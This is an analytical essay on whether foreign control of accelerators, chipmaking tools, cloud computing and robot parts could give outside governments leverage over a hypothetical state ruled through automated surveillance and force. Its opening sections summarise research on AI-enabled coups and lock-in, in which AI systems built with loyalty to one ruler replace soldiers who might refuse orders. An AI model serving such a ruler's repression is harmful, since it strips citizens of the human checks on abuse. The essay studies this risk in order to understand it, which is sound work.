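# Imported chips, computing power and spare parts as foreign leverage over a state ruled through AI

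## The kind of state in question and what it would have to import

An AI-ruled state is a hypothetical state whose ruler keeps control mainly through automated surveillance, policing and military force, with few human enforcers. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could make such a state possible, because a ruler with obedient machines would no longer depend on soldiers and police officers who can refuse an order. The ruler would instead depend on the specialised chips, data centres, software and spare parts that the machines need, and most countries buy most of these abroad.

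Foreign suppliers might therefore have leverage over the regime, meaning that they could change its conduct or capacity by withholding, or threatening to withhold, something it needs. The strength of that leverage would depend on how soon the regime would feel the loss, how long its existing equipment would last, and how far it could supply itself. There is no AI-ruled state to observe, so the evidence has to come from related areas, such as export controls on chips, companies that switched off their services, failure records from data centres, arms embargoes and economic models of automated industry.

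### Why rulers have needed soldiers and police

A ruler needs other people to enforce his orders. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, argued that because force is always on the side of the governed, every government, however despotic, rests on opinion. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". Modern political scientists make the same point in different terms. Svolik (2012), in a book that applies game theory to dictatorships, separates two conflicts that every dictator has to manage, one with the masses he rules and one with the elites he rules with. Armed men matter to both conflicts, because the dictator needs them against the masses and their commanders are among the people best placed to remove him.

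Soldiers sometimes hold back from using force on civilians. In 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Staff and members barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back, and the soldiers did not fire. The legal scholar Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, contrasts them with automated forces, which would follow the order without hesitation or shame. South Korea is a democracy, and soldiers elsewhere have often fired on unarmed people, so their restraint was never a reliable check, but a ruler still has to take it into account. Tokson also argues that a largely automated police force needs far fewer people, and that at the extreme one person in command of it could dominate an area without any human allies.

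The fullest version of the argument is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. It starts from the observation that even dictators rely on others. They need personnel for military force, civil servants to govern and a broad workforce to run the economy, and this spreads power through society. The report then considers AI systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and cyber attack, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers entirely. Developers could build loyalty to one person into these machines, so the ruler would not have to keep earning it as he must with human soldiers. Mutiny would then cease to be a danger. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force because AI could do the strikers' work, and the ruler could eventually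 replace even the people who had helped him to power.

Automation would not have to be complete for this to matter. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of the way, so a modest automated force might be enough to take power. (Holding a country for years is a larger job than seizing its capital, and the imports in question here serve the larger job.)

Davidson and colleagues say their argument depends on AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, when they wrote. They don't expect AI systems to obey a leader unquestioningly by default, because there would be pressure to make the systems follow the law. But they worry that a determined head of state could override that pressure, especially in a war or another emergency, when armies deploy new systems in a hurry.

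Present practice falls well short of the scenario. Tokson describes police robots in China that patrol public places, scan faces and follow wanted people until human police arrive. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, describes the gap as "seeing is not enforcing". AI has given autocrats new powers of surveillance, but the people who carry out the coercion can still shirk, defect or disobey.

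If that gap closed, could anything still bring such a ruler down? Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, lists reasons why governments have failed to last, including the ageing and death of leaders, technological or social change that favours new values, internal rebellion, and foreign intervention. The paper uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

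They divide rebellion into two kinds. In the first, supporters the state depends on, such as the army or the security services, launch a coup or let one happen. Automating those supporters' work makes this impossible. In the second, rebels defeat a state whose supporters stay loyal, which becomes implausible once the regime is powerful enough relative to its population.

Foreign intervention is harder to prevent through automation. The examples in *AGI and Lock-in* are mostly conquests, such as the defeat that ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. They also include subtler influences, such as the sight of richer and freer neighbours, but not a refusal to sell chips. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a world government would face no foreign threat. Their argument that an automated regime could resist every challenger assumes that the regime has "uncontested military and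 economic dominance" and that its AI systems produce the energy and materials it runs on. A middling country that buys its accelerators from abroad meets neither condition, so their conclusion about stability does not apply to it, although their point about mutiny does.

*AI-Enabled Coups* suggests, in half a sentence, supporting a supply chain for computing power that runs through several countries as one way to distribute decisions about AI among them. The proposal is meant to prevent coups. Whether suppliers could restrain a ruler who already commands the machines is a separate question, which depends on what those machines require.

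### The supply stack

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treats AI as the product of a stack of inputs, in which models depend on computing power, computing power on chips, and chips on electricity and refined minerals. Economists call the suppliers nearer the raw materials "upstream" and those nearer the final user "downstream". The layers are listed below from upstream to downstream, starting just above the minerals.

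Chipmaking tools are the machines that print and etch circuits onto silicon wafers. Fabs are the factories that use those tools to make chips.

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the calculations of AI models, such as a data-centre GPU. Its thousands of cores work in parallel on the few operations AI uses most, chiefly matrix multiplication. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) identifies such chips as the most costly item in an AI data centre. An accelerator can work only as fast as data reaches it, so manufacturers stack several memory chips and place the stack right beside the processor, in the same package. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) rates this high-bandwidth memory, and the packaging that joins it to the processor, as no less important than the processor itself. Firms in several countries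 each do one step of production, with American companies strongest in design and South Korean ones central to memory. The finished part usually reaches the buyer on a board or in a rack.

Data centres house the racks and provide power, cooling and fast connections between machines. Cloud services rent out data centres' computing power over a network, often to customers in another country.

The next layer is software, including model weights and updates. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored as a file. Updates are corrected or improved versions that developers later issue for models and the programs around them.

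Drones and robots are the part of the system that citizens would meet in the street. They carry cameras and sometimes weapons, and they contain motors, batteries and small chips of their own. The whole system also needs spare parts, such as propellers for drones and fans and power supplies for data centres.

Some of these steps are chokepoints, controlled by so few suppliers that those suppliers can block everyone downstream. Akimitsu finds the upstream layers much more concentrated than the downstream ones. Losing access to an upstream input is a greater worry than a price rise, because the final product can't be made without the input, but the input is such a small share of the product's cost that even a steep price rise barely affects the total.

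The effect of a cutoff, when foreign suppliers stop delivering, would depend on what they had been supplying. A regime that rents computing power could lose it the same day. One that owns its accelerators would feel an embargo on new ones only as the old ones failed or fell behind. An embargo on chipmaking tools would not directly affect a country without a chip factory.

### Training, inference and open weights

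Whether a regime has to keep buying chips also depends on how it uses them. In training, a computer repeatedly runs enormous amounts of data through a model and adjusts its weights until its outputs are good. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to match a face on camera against a list of wanted people. Training the most capable models takes a very large cluster of accelerators weeks or months, but inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, and a ruler who watches a population through cameras uses it day and night.

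An AI-ruled state could in principle use models trained by others instead of training its own. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and typically sells access over a network, so it can cut the state off. An open-weight model has public weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the developer. Once a regime has copied the weights, no supplier can take them back, and they don't wear out as chips and batteries do.

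However, "open" models differ in how much their developers release. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* distinguishes a model's code, documentation and data, and counts the weights as data. A developer can publish some of these and keep the rest. A state with only the weights can run and adapt the model, but without the training data and code it would struggle to build the next one from scratch.

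The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update published that November, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a state relying on them would lose less quality than one might expect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which is about poorer countries rather than dictators, points out that a state without GPUs can download a smaller open-weight model, run it on conventional servers and adapt it to local needs. Users can also remove the developer's safety restrictions, which a repressive government would presumably want to do.

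That paper also cites a finding from Stanford's AI Index that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs were falling by about 30 per cent a year, which would only roughly halve them over those two years, so most of the drop must have come from other sources, presumably smaller models, better software and price competition. This matters for a regime under embargo because a fixed stock of chips can do more each year if better software keeps arriving. But GPT-3.5 is old and weak by current standards, and nobody has shown that the same trend holds for whatever AI a ruler would need to police a country.

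### Three invented states

Three imaginary regimes illustrate the differences. The renting state rents computing power and AI models from foreign providers. Its cameras and drones are at home, but the computing runs on the providers' machines, under contracts the providers can end. The owning state runs its own copies of models in its own data centres, on hardware bought abroad, but makes neither the hardware nor the models. The producing state makes a large share of its own chips, models and machines, so the goods worth withholding from it are the tools, materials and components used to make them. A real government would probably mix these, for example by owning the computers behind its police cameras and renting those that run its tax office.

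The owning state is the main example in what follows, and the figures for it are illustrative, not taken from a real country. Its minimum force is the smallest amount of working computing power and machines with which the regime can keep control. That includes 20,000 accelerators, out of 30,000 installed. The state also needs 4,000 of the 6,000 patrol drones it flies and 1,000 of its 1,500 ground robots.

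Finnveden and colleagues estimated, from 2022 figures, that eight of Nvidia's A100 chips perform about as many calculations per second as a human brain, or more. On that very rough basis, the minimum force of 20,000 accelerators equals about 2,500 human minds working around the clock. Assigning one such mind to each inhabitant of a country of ten million would take 80 million A100s. Newer accelerators are more powerful, but the state would still have to ration its best models, using simple programs to match faces and number plates and passing only suspicious cases to the better models.

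Holdout time is the time from a cutoff until working equipment falls below the minimum force. Suppose the owning state lost 2,000 accelerators a year and could replace none. Its margin of 10,000 would last five years, or two years if it lost 5,000 a year. Drones and robots have their own margins and rates of loss, and the holdout ends when any one kind of equipment falls below its minimum. Holdout time is compared with replacement time, which is the time the regime needs to find or build another source of the imports it lost.

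## When a dependence on imports gives outsiders power

Imports alone do not give an outside government leverage over the regime. The owning state buys all its accelerators abroad, but so do many countries that take no orders from their suppliers. In *Power and Interdependence*, a standard text on international relations first published in 1977, Keohane and Nye (2012) explain why the value of trade is a poor guide to leverage. A country that imports all its oil is likely to depend on its suppliers more than a country that spends the same sum on foreign furs, jewellery and perfume, because an interruption would do it more harm. Power comes from unequal dependence, since the side that would suffer less from an interruption can use the relationship to bargain. Even so, the government in the stronger position may fail to get what it wants.

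A regime that depends on imports can still ignore a threat to cut off supplies if it has a large stockpile or a second supplier. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* defines AI coercion as using or withholding AI systems, networks and hardware to influence another country. It overlooks these cases when it asserts that "the mere fact of dependence creates leverage".

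### Hubs, cutoffs and surveillance

Keohane and Nye wrote mainly about dependence between pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) looks at the shape of whole networks. Banks, internet firms and manufacturers tend to connect through whichever intermediary already has the most connections, so a few hubs handle most of the traffic. A government with authority over a hub can exclude a rival from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The government can also read what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could watch everybody.

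One example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions. European and American banks set it up in 1973 to replace telegrams and telex, and by 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for about 11,000 institutions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records and used them to trace terrorist financing. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. Iran's negotiators then made lifting that ban a priority in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal.

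According to Farrell and Newman, a government can exploit a hub on its territory only if it has laws and agencies that can direct the hub. The United States had most of the large internet companies within its jurisdiction and used them extensively for surveillance. But it seldom used them to cut other countries off, partly because it lacked the legal tools and partly because successive administrations thought an open internet served American interests.

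Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, notes that a country can leave a single partner more easily than a network that everybody uses, and that technologies with massive fixed costs are generally harder to displace. Chip manufacturing has such costs. However, *Weaponizing Interdependence & Global Value Chains*, a case study of American controls on the Chinese company Huawei, argues that analysts of supply chains should examine each step of production rather than the shape of the network. Foreign Affairs' *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), written three months after the United States imposed broad chip controls on China, uses semiconductors as its example of how hard it is to turn supply chains into weapons.

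Some of this doubt arises because a bank that loses SWIFT can't send its next message, whereas an accelerator delivered last year keeps calculating. A foreign government would therefore find it easier to cut off or monitor a state that rents its computing power than one that owns its machines. Farrell and Newman count cloud providers among the new hubs, and a provider's home government might learn how much computing the regime uses and when. If the regime owned its machines, that government would have to estimate how many still work from sales records and intelligence.

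### Denial, bargaining, slowing and sabotage

Governments that withhold goods have different aims, and a measure that serves one aim may be useless for another.

Denial aims to deprive the target of a capacity. The strategist Thomas Schelling described export controls in roughly this way in 1958. His definition, quoted in the Foreign Service Journal (2025), was that they should reduce another country's military strength by enough to justify what they cost the country imposing them. Denial succeeds against the owning state when its working equipment falls below the minimum force. The ruler does not have to agree to anything, and the suppliers have no reason to resume deliveries.

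A supplier can threaten a cutoff, or offer to end one, to obtain something else, such as the release of prisoners. This bargaining works only if the ruler can get the goods by complying. A ruler who expects the embargo to continue whatever he does has no reason to give way, so a supplier can't easily bargain while also trying to deny the goods permanently.

Slowing a rival's progress is a more modest aim. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts that he also presented export controls as a way to impose costs on adversaries and degrade their capabilities over time. Such a policy can work even if the rival keeps improving, as long as it improves more slowly than it otherwise would. That may matter a lot in a contest between great powers,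 but a ruler who already has enough machines to police his own population can live with slower growth.

However, an embargo that starts early enough can prevent a state from automating its police, not just delay it. Suppose the state had installed only 10,000 accelerators when the embargo began, half the minimum it needed. It could not finish automating its police, and the ruler would still need the human enforcers he had hoped to replace. If the embargo began two years later, with 30,000 installed, he would stay in control for as long as the machines lasted.

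A supplier's aim also affects how much it has to withhold. Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, points out that in the world wars, attempts to deprive an enemy of war potential ended in embargoes on almost everything, because very few goods are irrelevant to a war effort. Suppliers who wanted only to disable automated policing could start with a much shorter list, but they would face the same pressure to lengthen it, because automated police also depend on ordinary computers, motors and batteries.

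Sabotage means damaging or disabling equipment that the target already has. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, mention a reported example involving TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and ASML, the Dutch company that is the only manufacturer of the machines used to print the most advanced chips. The two companies reportedly developed a way to disable those machines remotely if an invader seized the factories. A stockpile protects a regime against an embargo but offers little protection against a hidden switch in every machine in the stockpile. Sabotage falls outside the definition of a lever because the supplier withholds nothing. (A machine that needs regular permission from its maker to keep running is a borderline case.)

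### Five premises

The argument that imports give outsiders power over an AI-ruled state has five premises, each of which could turn out to be false.

1. The regime's force needs certain inputs. This fails if the ruler can hold the country without them, perhaps by going back to human police or by making do with old cameras and ordinary servers. Showing that the regime buys a lot of accelerators does not establish the premise, because it may use most of them for business or prestige.

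2. Foreign states control those inputs. A large market share is not enough, because the IMF (2026) counts an input as a chokepoint only if alternatives are also hard to find. Home production would refute the premise, and so would a market as varied as the one for oil, which Farrell and Newman describe as having no single point of control. The supplier's government also has to be able to stop the sale. If a company can legally ship from a subsidiary elsewhere, or smugglers can buy the goods in a third country, the government controls less than the company's market share implies.

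3. The regime's holdout time is shorter than its replacement time. A big enough stockpile would refute this. So would equipment that lasts longer than expected, or a substitute that the regime can obtain quickly.

4. The suppliers act together and keep at it. A single defector with spare capacity could refute this, as could a change of government in a supplier country. CSET's *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* reports that controls by one country work less well than joint ones. There are exceptions, since SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks again in 2018 under American pressure and against the EU's wishes.

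5. The loss disables the ruler or makes the ruler yield. A ruler who concentrated his remaining machines around the capital, and left the provinces to themselves, might survive well below what outsiders took to be his minimum. He might also prefer years of decline to any concession that endangered him.

All five conditions have to hold at once. If each were 80 per cent likely and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be only about one in three. They are not really independent, though. For example, suppliers who expect quick results are more likely to stay united.

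The last two premises apply differently to denial and bargaining. For denial, the suppliers must keep up the embargo until the equipment fails. In a bargain, the ruler may give way much earlier because he can work out when the equipment will fail, but only if he believes the suppliers would keep up the embargo that long.

### Holdout time against replacement time

The comparison of holdout time with replacement time is the easiest of the five premises to put in numbers. Keohane and Nye make a related distinction between sensitivity, which is how much an outside change hurts a country before it adjusts its policies, and vulnerability, which is how much the change still hurts afterwards. A regime can be very sensitive but hardly vulnerable. The renting state, for example, might lose its computing within an hour of a cutoff but have it back within a week if another provider had room. Its holdout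 time would be almost zero, but the cutoff would give outsiders leverage for a week at most.

The regime can start looking for a replacement before a cutoff. If it starts *s* years in advance, the cutoff gives outsiders leverage only if the regime's holdout time is shorter than its replacement time minus *s*. Suppose the regime can hold out for two years and needs six years to develop another source. If it started on the day of the cutoff, it would be short of machines for four years. If it had started five years before the cutoff, in response to an earlier threat, the new source would be ready one year after the cutoff, a year before the regime would run short.

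Threats and trial cutoffs alert a state to the danger of depending on imports. Drezner cites the 2010 dispute in which China withheld rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, from Japan. The pressure appears to have worked at the time, but in the long term it weakened China's ability to coerce. According to Farrell and Newman, the American decision to cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE appears to have led China's government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers.

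### How the form of dependence sets the speed

An import cutoff hurts a regime sooner the more it relies on daily deliveries rather than on what it already has. Just Security gives an example from energy. A country that burns imported fuel needs the next shipment, while a country that has installed imported solar panels can expect 25 to 30 years of electricity from them, even if the manufacturer stops selling to it.

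A supplier can stop a rented service within hours. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic, an American AI developer, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, report that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everybody. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Part of Farrell and Newman's account is now out of date, because the American government has shown that it can legally make a technology company cut off foreigners.

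A copied model that gets no more updates gradually becomes less effective, probably over months, as people change how they talk and learn to evade it. Accelerators, drones and robots wear out over years, at different rates. The lack of a chip factory takes longest to matter, because a country with working chips doesn't need one until those chips have to be replaced. Building an advanced chip industry can take a decade or more. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China, which has far more money and engineers than the owning state, will not have a working domestic version of ASML's most advanced machine before 2030.

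Dependence is often hardest to escape when a cutoff takes a long time to cause harm. A state that rents computing power from abroad might find another cloud provider in days, while a state that owns its chips would have years to prepare for a shortage of replacements but might be unable to prevent it. A slow embargo is also difficult for suppliers, because if it takes five years to work, every participating country has to maintain it through elections, lobbying and other crises.

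### Three test cases

**A ruler with ten times the equipment he needs.** Give the owning state 200,000 accelerators in place of 30,000, and keep its minimum at 20,000. If the regime loses the same fraction *f* of its working machines each year, a stock of *N* falls to a minimum of *M* after

T = ln(N/M) ÷ −ln(1 − f)

years. At a loss of one in fifteen a year, the original 30,000 machines last almost six years and the 200,000 last about 33. At a loss of one in six, the larger stock lasts between twelve and thirteen years. This ruler imports everything and makes nothing, but for a decade or more no supplier could disable him by refusing to sell. The surplus has to cover every kind of equipment, however, because spare accelerators are no help to a ruler whose drones have no batteries. He would also be in trouble sooner if his minimum rose, for instance because his opponents acquired better technology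 of their own.

If a ruler has two rival suppliers, neither has much leverage alone, because the other can take over its orders if it stops selling. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, three economists who estimate the coercive power that countries get from trade and finance, find that this power rises disproportionately as a country approaches control of the entire supply of an input. Even a small alternative source would therefore weaken the leverage considerably. If the owning state was losing 2,000 accelerators a year, a second supplier that could provide only 1,000 a year would extend its holdout time from five years to ten, and one that could provide 2,000 would extend it indefinitely. Two rival chip companies that both depend on ASML's machines would give the ruler much less protection than their rivalry suggests, so the count of suppliers has to include those further upstream.

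A ruler may get all his imported chips, computing power and spare parts from a single foreign patron, be unable to hold out long without them, and need a long time to replace them. The patron then has leverage over him, but it wants him to stay in power. It might use that leverage to obtain a naval base or a vote at the United Nations, and it would have little reason to use it on behalf of the ruler's subjects. Other countries would have to put pressure on the patron, which may be far stronger than its client. Any claim about foreign leverage over a regime should therefore name who holds it and what they want from it, since the holder could be the government keeping the regime in place.

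### Do chokepoints restrain states?

The most direct recent evidence that chokepoints affect how governments behave concerns war. Pham and Scholten argue that dependence on inputs nobody else can supply deters an attack, while the volume of trade does little to deter one. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite its large energy trade, and afterwards redirected its exports with manageable disruption. Japan dealt with its need for oil in the Second World War by seizing the oil fields of what is now Indonesia. An army that captured TSMC's chip factories would find it harder to secure a supply, because the factories would still need Dutch machines, German optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals.

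The study behind the essay, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), tests this with a qualitative comparative analysis of all international crises and whether they escalated. Researchers using this method record which conditions were present in each case and look for combinations that go with a given outcome. A case study of semiconductors in relations between Taiwan, China and the United States illustrates the mechanism. The study concludes that trade within complex supply chains promotes peace on the whole. Many earlier studies could hardly have detected such an effect because most rely on total trade in finished goods, as IGCC's *How Economic Interdependence Shapes International Security* observes.

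The finding supports one part of the argument about AI-ruled states, that war would be a poor way for a ruler to shorten his replacement time for accelerators. He could try to conquer oil if he ran short of it, but he could not capture an accelerator supply chain spread over half a dozen countries. The study is weaker evidence on whether a cutoff would make him yield. It covers only crises that had already begun, so it leaves out any disputes that trade may have prevented. China's restraint over Taiwan could also be due more to the risk of fighting the United States than to its need for lithography machines. The study also measures escalation between states, and a ruler would probably endure much more harm before giving up his means of repression than before giving up an invasion, because without them he may lose his position or his life.

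Pham and Scholten also warn that using a chokepoint encourages the target to find ways around it, and they recommend narrow controls with clear conditions for removal. This advice is hard to apply to AI-ruled states, because an early embargo has the best chance of stopping a ruler before he reaches his minimum force, but it also gives him the longest time to find other suppliers if it fails.

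## Which countries control chips, chipmaking tools and machine parts

No single government could cut off everything an AI-ruled state would need to import. The United States and its partners control most of the steps in making advanced chips, while China makes many of the parts used in drones and robots. The premise that foreign states control the regime's inputs therefore needs to be tested separately for each input.

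Most of the market positions below come from Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, which compares the two sides layer by layer. Rhodium, a research firm known for its work on the Chinese economy, counts as partners the other G7 countries, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. The figure for accelerator design comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how many AI chips each company sells.

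| Input | Main suppliers | Governments best placed to stop sales |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands, United States |
| Leading-edge fabs | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (about 85%), Micron (about 15%) | South Korea, United States |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia (over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity), Google, Amazon | United States |
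| Rare earths for magnets | Chinese refiners (nearly all dysprosium and terbium) | China |
| Motors, batteries and sensors for robots | Mostly Chinese firms (about 63% of the humanoid robot supply chain) | China |
| Precision gears for robots | Harmonic Drive, Green Harmonic | United States and partners, China |
| Commercial drones | DJI | China |

### From lithography machines to accelerators

ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits, is the industry's best-known chokepoint, but a fab also needs machines to deposit, etch, clean and inspect each layer. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, a primer on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the main suppliers of these machines as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASM International in the Netherlands. Two American firms, Synopsys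 and Cadence, lead in chip design software. Foreign firms still supply about three quarters of the chipmaking tools sold in China, though Chinese rivals are gaining.

Fabs also need regular servicing and spare parts from the toolmakers. Rhodium Group expects the machines in Chinese fabs to deteriorate and eventually fail without them. By withholding them, a supplier can therefore damage a chip industry that has already bought its equipment, but only as the machines wear out.

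The Dutch and Japanese governments license their own companies' exports, so Washington can't halt this trade just by ordering American firms to stop. It also claims authority over foreign goods that contain American technology, and has used that claim alongside diplomacy to get its allies to cooperate. The United States therefore shares control over lithography with its allies, and that control would weaken if the Netherlands refused to cooperate.

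Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Huawei and SMIC, a Chinese contract chipmaker, have produced advanced chips at 7 nanometres. TSMC has more than 11 times as much working capacity in newer generations as Huawei and SMIC have at 7 nanometres. TSMC and Samsung are already moving most of their advanced production to 2 nanometres and below.

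High-bandwidth memory may be harder to replace than the processor beside it. Three companies make almost all of it, and the United States has banned its sale to China. Huawei and other Chinese designers have been using limited stockpiles of foreign memory. The Chinese company CXMT aimed to start mass production of its own version in 2026, but Rhodium Group considers its ability to do so unproven. For now, a regime that switched from Nvidia to Huawei chips would still depend indirectly on memory makers in South Korea and the United States.

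Accelerator design looks more competitive, with several companies producing large numbers of chips. A ruler could play Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD off against each other on price, but all four are American and have to obey the same export rules.

### Magnets, motors and gears

Robot motors need strong, compact magnets, which manufacturers make from neodymium, iron and boron, usually with a little dysprosium or terbium. China refines nearly all of the world's dysprosium and terbium. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced that it would require a licence for cross-border sales, anywhere in the world, of magnets and products containing them if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up at least 0.1 per cent of the contents. Rhodium Group doubts that China could enforce the rule on a large scale, but thinks the threat of selective enforcement might be enough to influence other governments.

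China suspended those controls within weeks. In exchange, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The American suspension lasts until 9 November 2026. So China has already used its hold on materials to win a concession on technology controls. It might do the same to protect a friendly ruler from an American embargo, especially as chipmaking tools contain these magnets. New suppliers would take years to appear, because a rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years to develop on average.

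China has a strong position in finished components, but buyers can get around some of it by paying more. Rhodium Group cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that replacing every Chinese part in Tesla's second-generation Optimus, a humanoid robot, would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000. If the owning state's 1,500 ground robots had similar costs, buying a new fleet without Chinese parts would cost about $130 million more. A ruler whose survival depended on those robots would probably pay. The estimate assumes that other suppliers could deliver the parts, but they might struggle if China also withheld the metals for the magnets.

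Precision gears are a weaker chokepoint because a regime could buy them from either of two companies. A robot's joints need compact gears, called harmonic reducers, that turn a motor's fast rotation into slow, exact movement. Harmonic Drive is the established maker, but Green Harmonic, in Suzhou, China, now sells gears of similar quality for about 30 per cent less.

The same is true of the simple chips that manage power, read sensors and control motors. A humanoid robot may contain about a thousand of them. China made 40 per cent of the world's older-process chips in 2025, and American, European, Japanese and Taiwanese companies still make many. An embargo on these chips would need both blocs to take part, and they would also have to stop a ruler's agents from buying parts intended for cars and washing machines.

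### American chip controls since 2022

The United States began its current controls on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The controls were meant to limit the training of frontier models without restricting trade in ordinary chips.

The chip rule combined a limit on calculating speed with a limit on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which complied with the rule by exchanging data at 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600, but otherwise closely resembled its best chip, the H100. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia sold about 116,000 H800s in 2023, almost four times the number of accelerators the owning state has installed.

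BIS tightened the rules in October 2023 and extended them beyond China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that BIS would by default refuse to approve exports of advanced chips to Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo. A small dictatorship on that list therefore already faces strict chip controls, while one on good terms with Washington may face none. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls.

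The most ambitious rule, the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, divided the world into three tiers. Close allies could buy American-designed chips without limit, most other countries faced an annual cap, and embargoed countries remained almost entirely shut out. Buyers in the middle tier also had to make commitments about security and use, including a promise not to use the chips for human rights violations. That condition would have given Washington a reason to refuse chips to a repressive ruler who was not an enemy. But BIS began to withdraw the framework on 13 May 2025, two days before its main requirements were due to take effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

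In May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS confirmed that older rules still required exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign branches of companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. Meanwhile the government had made some sales to China itself easier. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for licensing these exports, including that a product's shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of its shipments to American users.

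These rules still allowed Chinese companies to rent computing power from data centres abroad. BIS (2026) said its November rule was meant to stop companies from using such rentals to get around the limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or any arms-embargoed country. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sent there could be diverted, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States.

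The rule also makes it harder to order custom chips from a foreign fab. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips fall under its controls, and it has narrowed the ways fabs can rebut that presumption when an unapproved company supplied the design. A regime could not easily avoid the controls on Nvidia's chips by designing its own accelerator and ordering it from TSMC through a front company.

Congress is close to writing further controls into law. By 4 December 2026 the leaders of both chambers had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, though the final text had not yet appeared, as Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports:

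- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. It also covers remote access. A summary by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026), the bill's sponsor, adds that the Commerce Department would have to certify that exports of less advanced chips would not give unauthorised users remote access.
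- The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips have gone.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and would give partner countries 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Negotiators softened it, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

The export thresholds are based on what matters for training frontier models, not on what automated police need, so a chip below them may be good enough for matching faces. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. If such a chip cost $12,000, Epoch AI's price for the H20, a slower Nvidia chip, the owning state could replace 2,000 of them for $24 million, or 1 per cent of that $2.4 billion.

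### Smuggling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were bringing computers with his company's chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that lawmakers also worry about intermediaries in Southeast Asia. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that senators questioned Huang about sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore.

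Estimates of how many chips are smuggled have to rest on indirect evidence, such as court cases, resellers' advertisements and chips missing from the places that supposedly bought them. For a small state, legal production gives a useful sense of scale. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2024 add up to about 2.7 million sales of H100s and H200s, Nvidia's leading accelerators at the time. Diverting one chip in a thousand would have given smugglers 2,700 to sell, and diverting one in a hundred would have given them 27,000.

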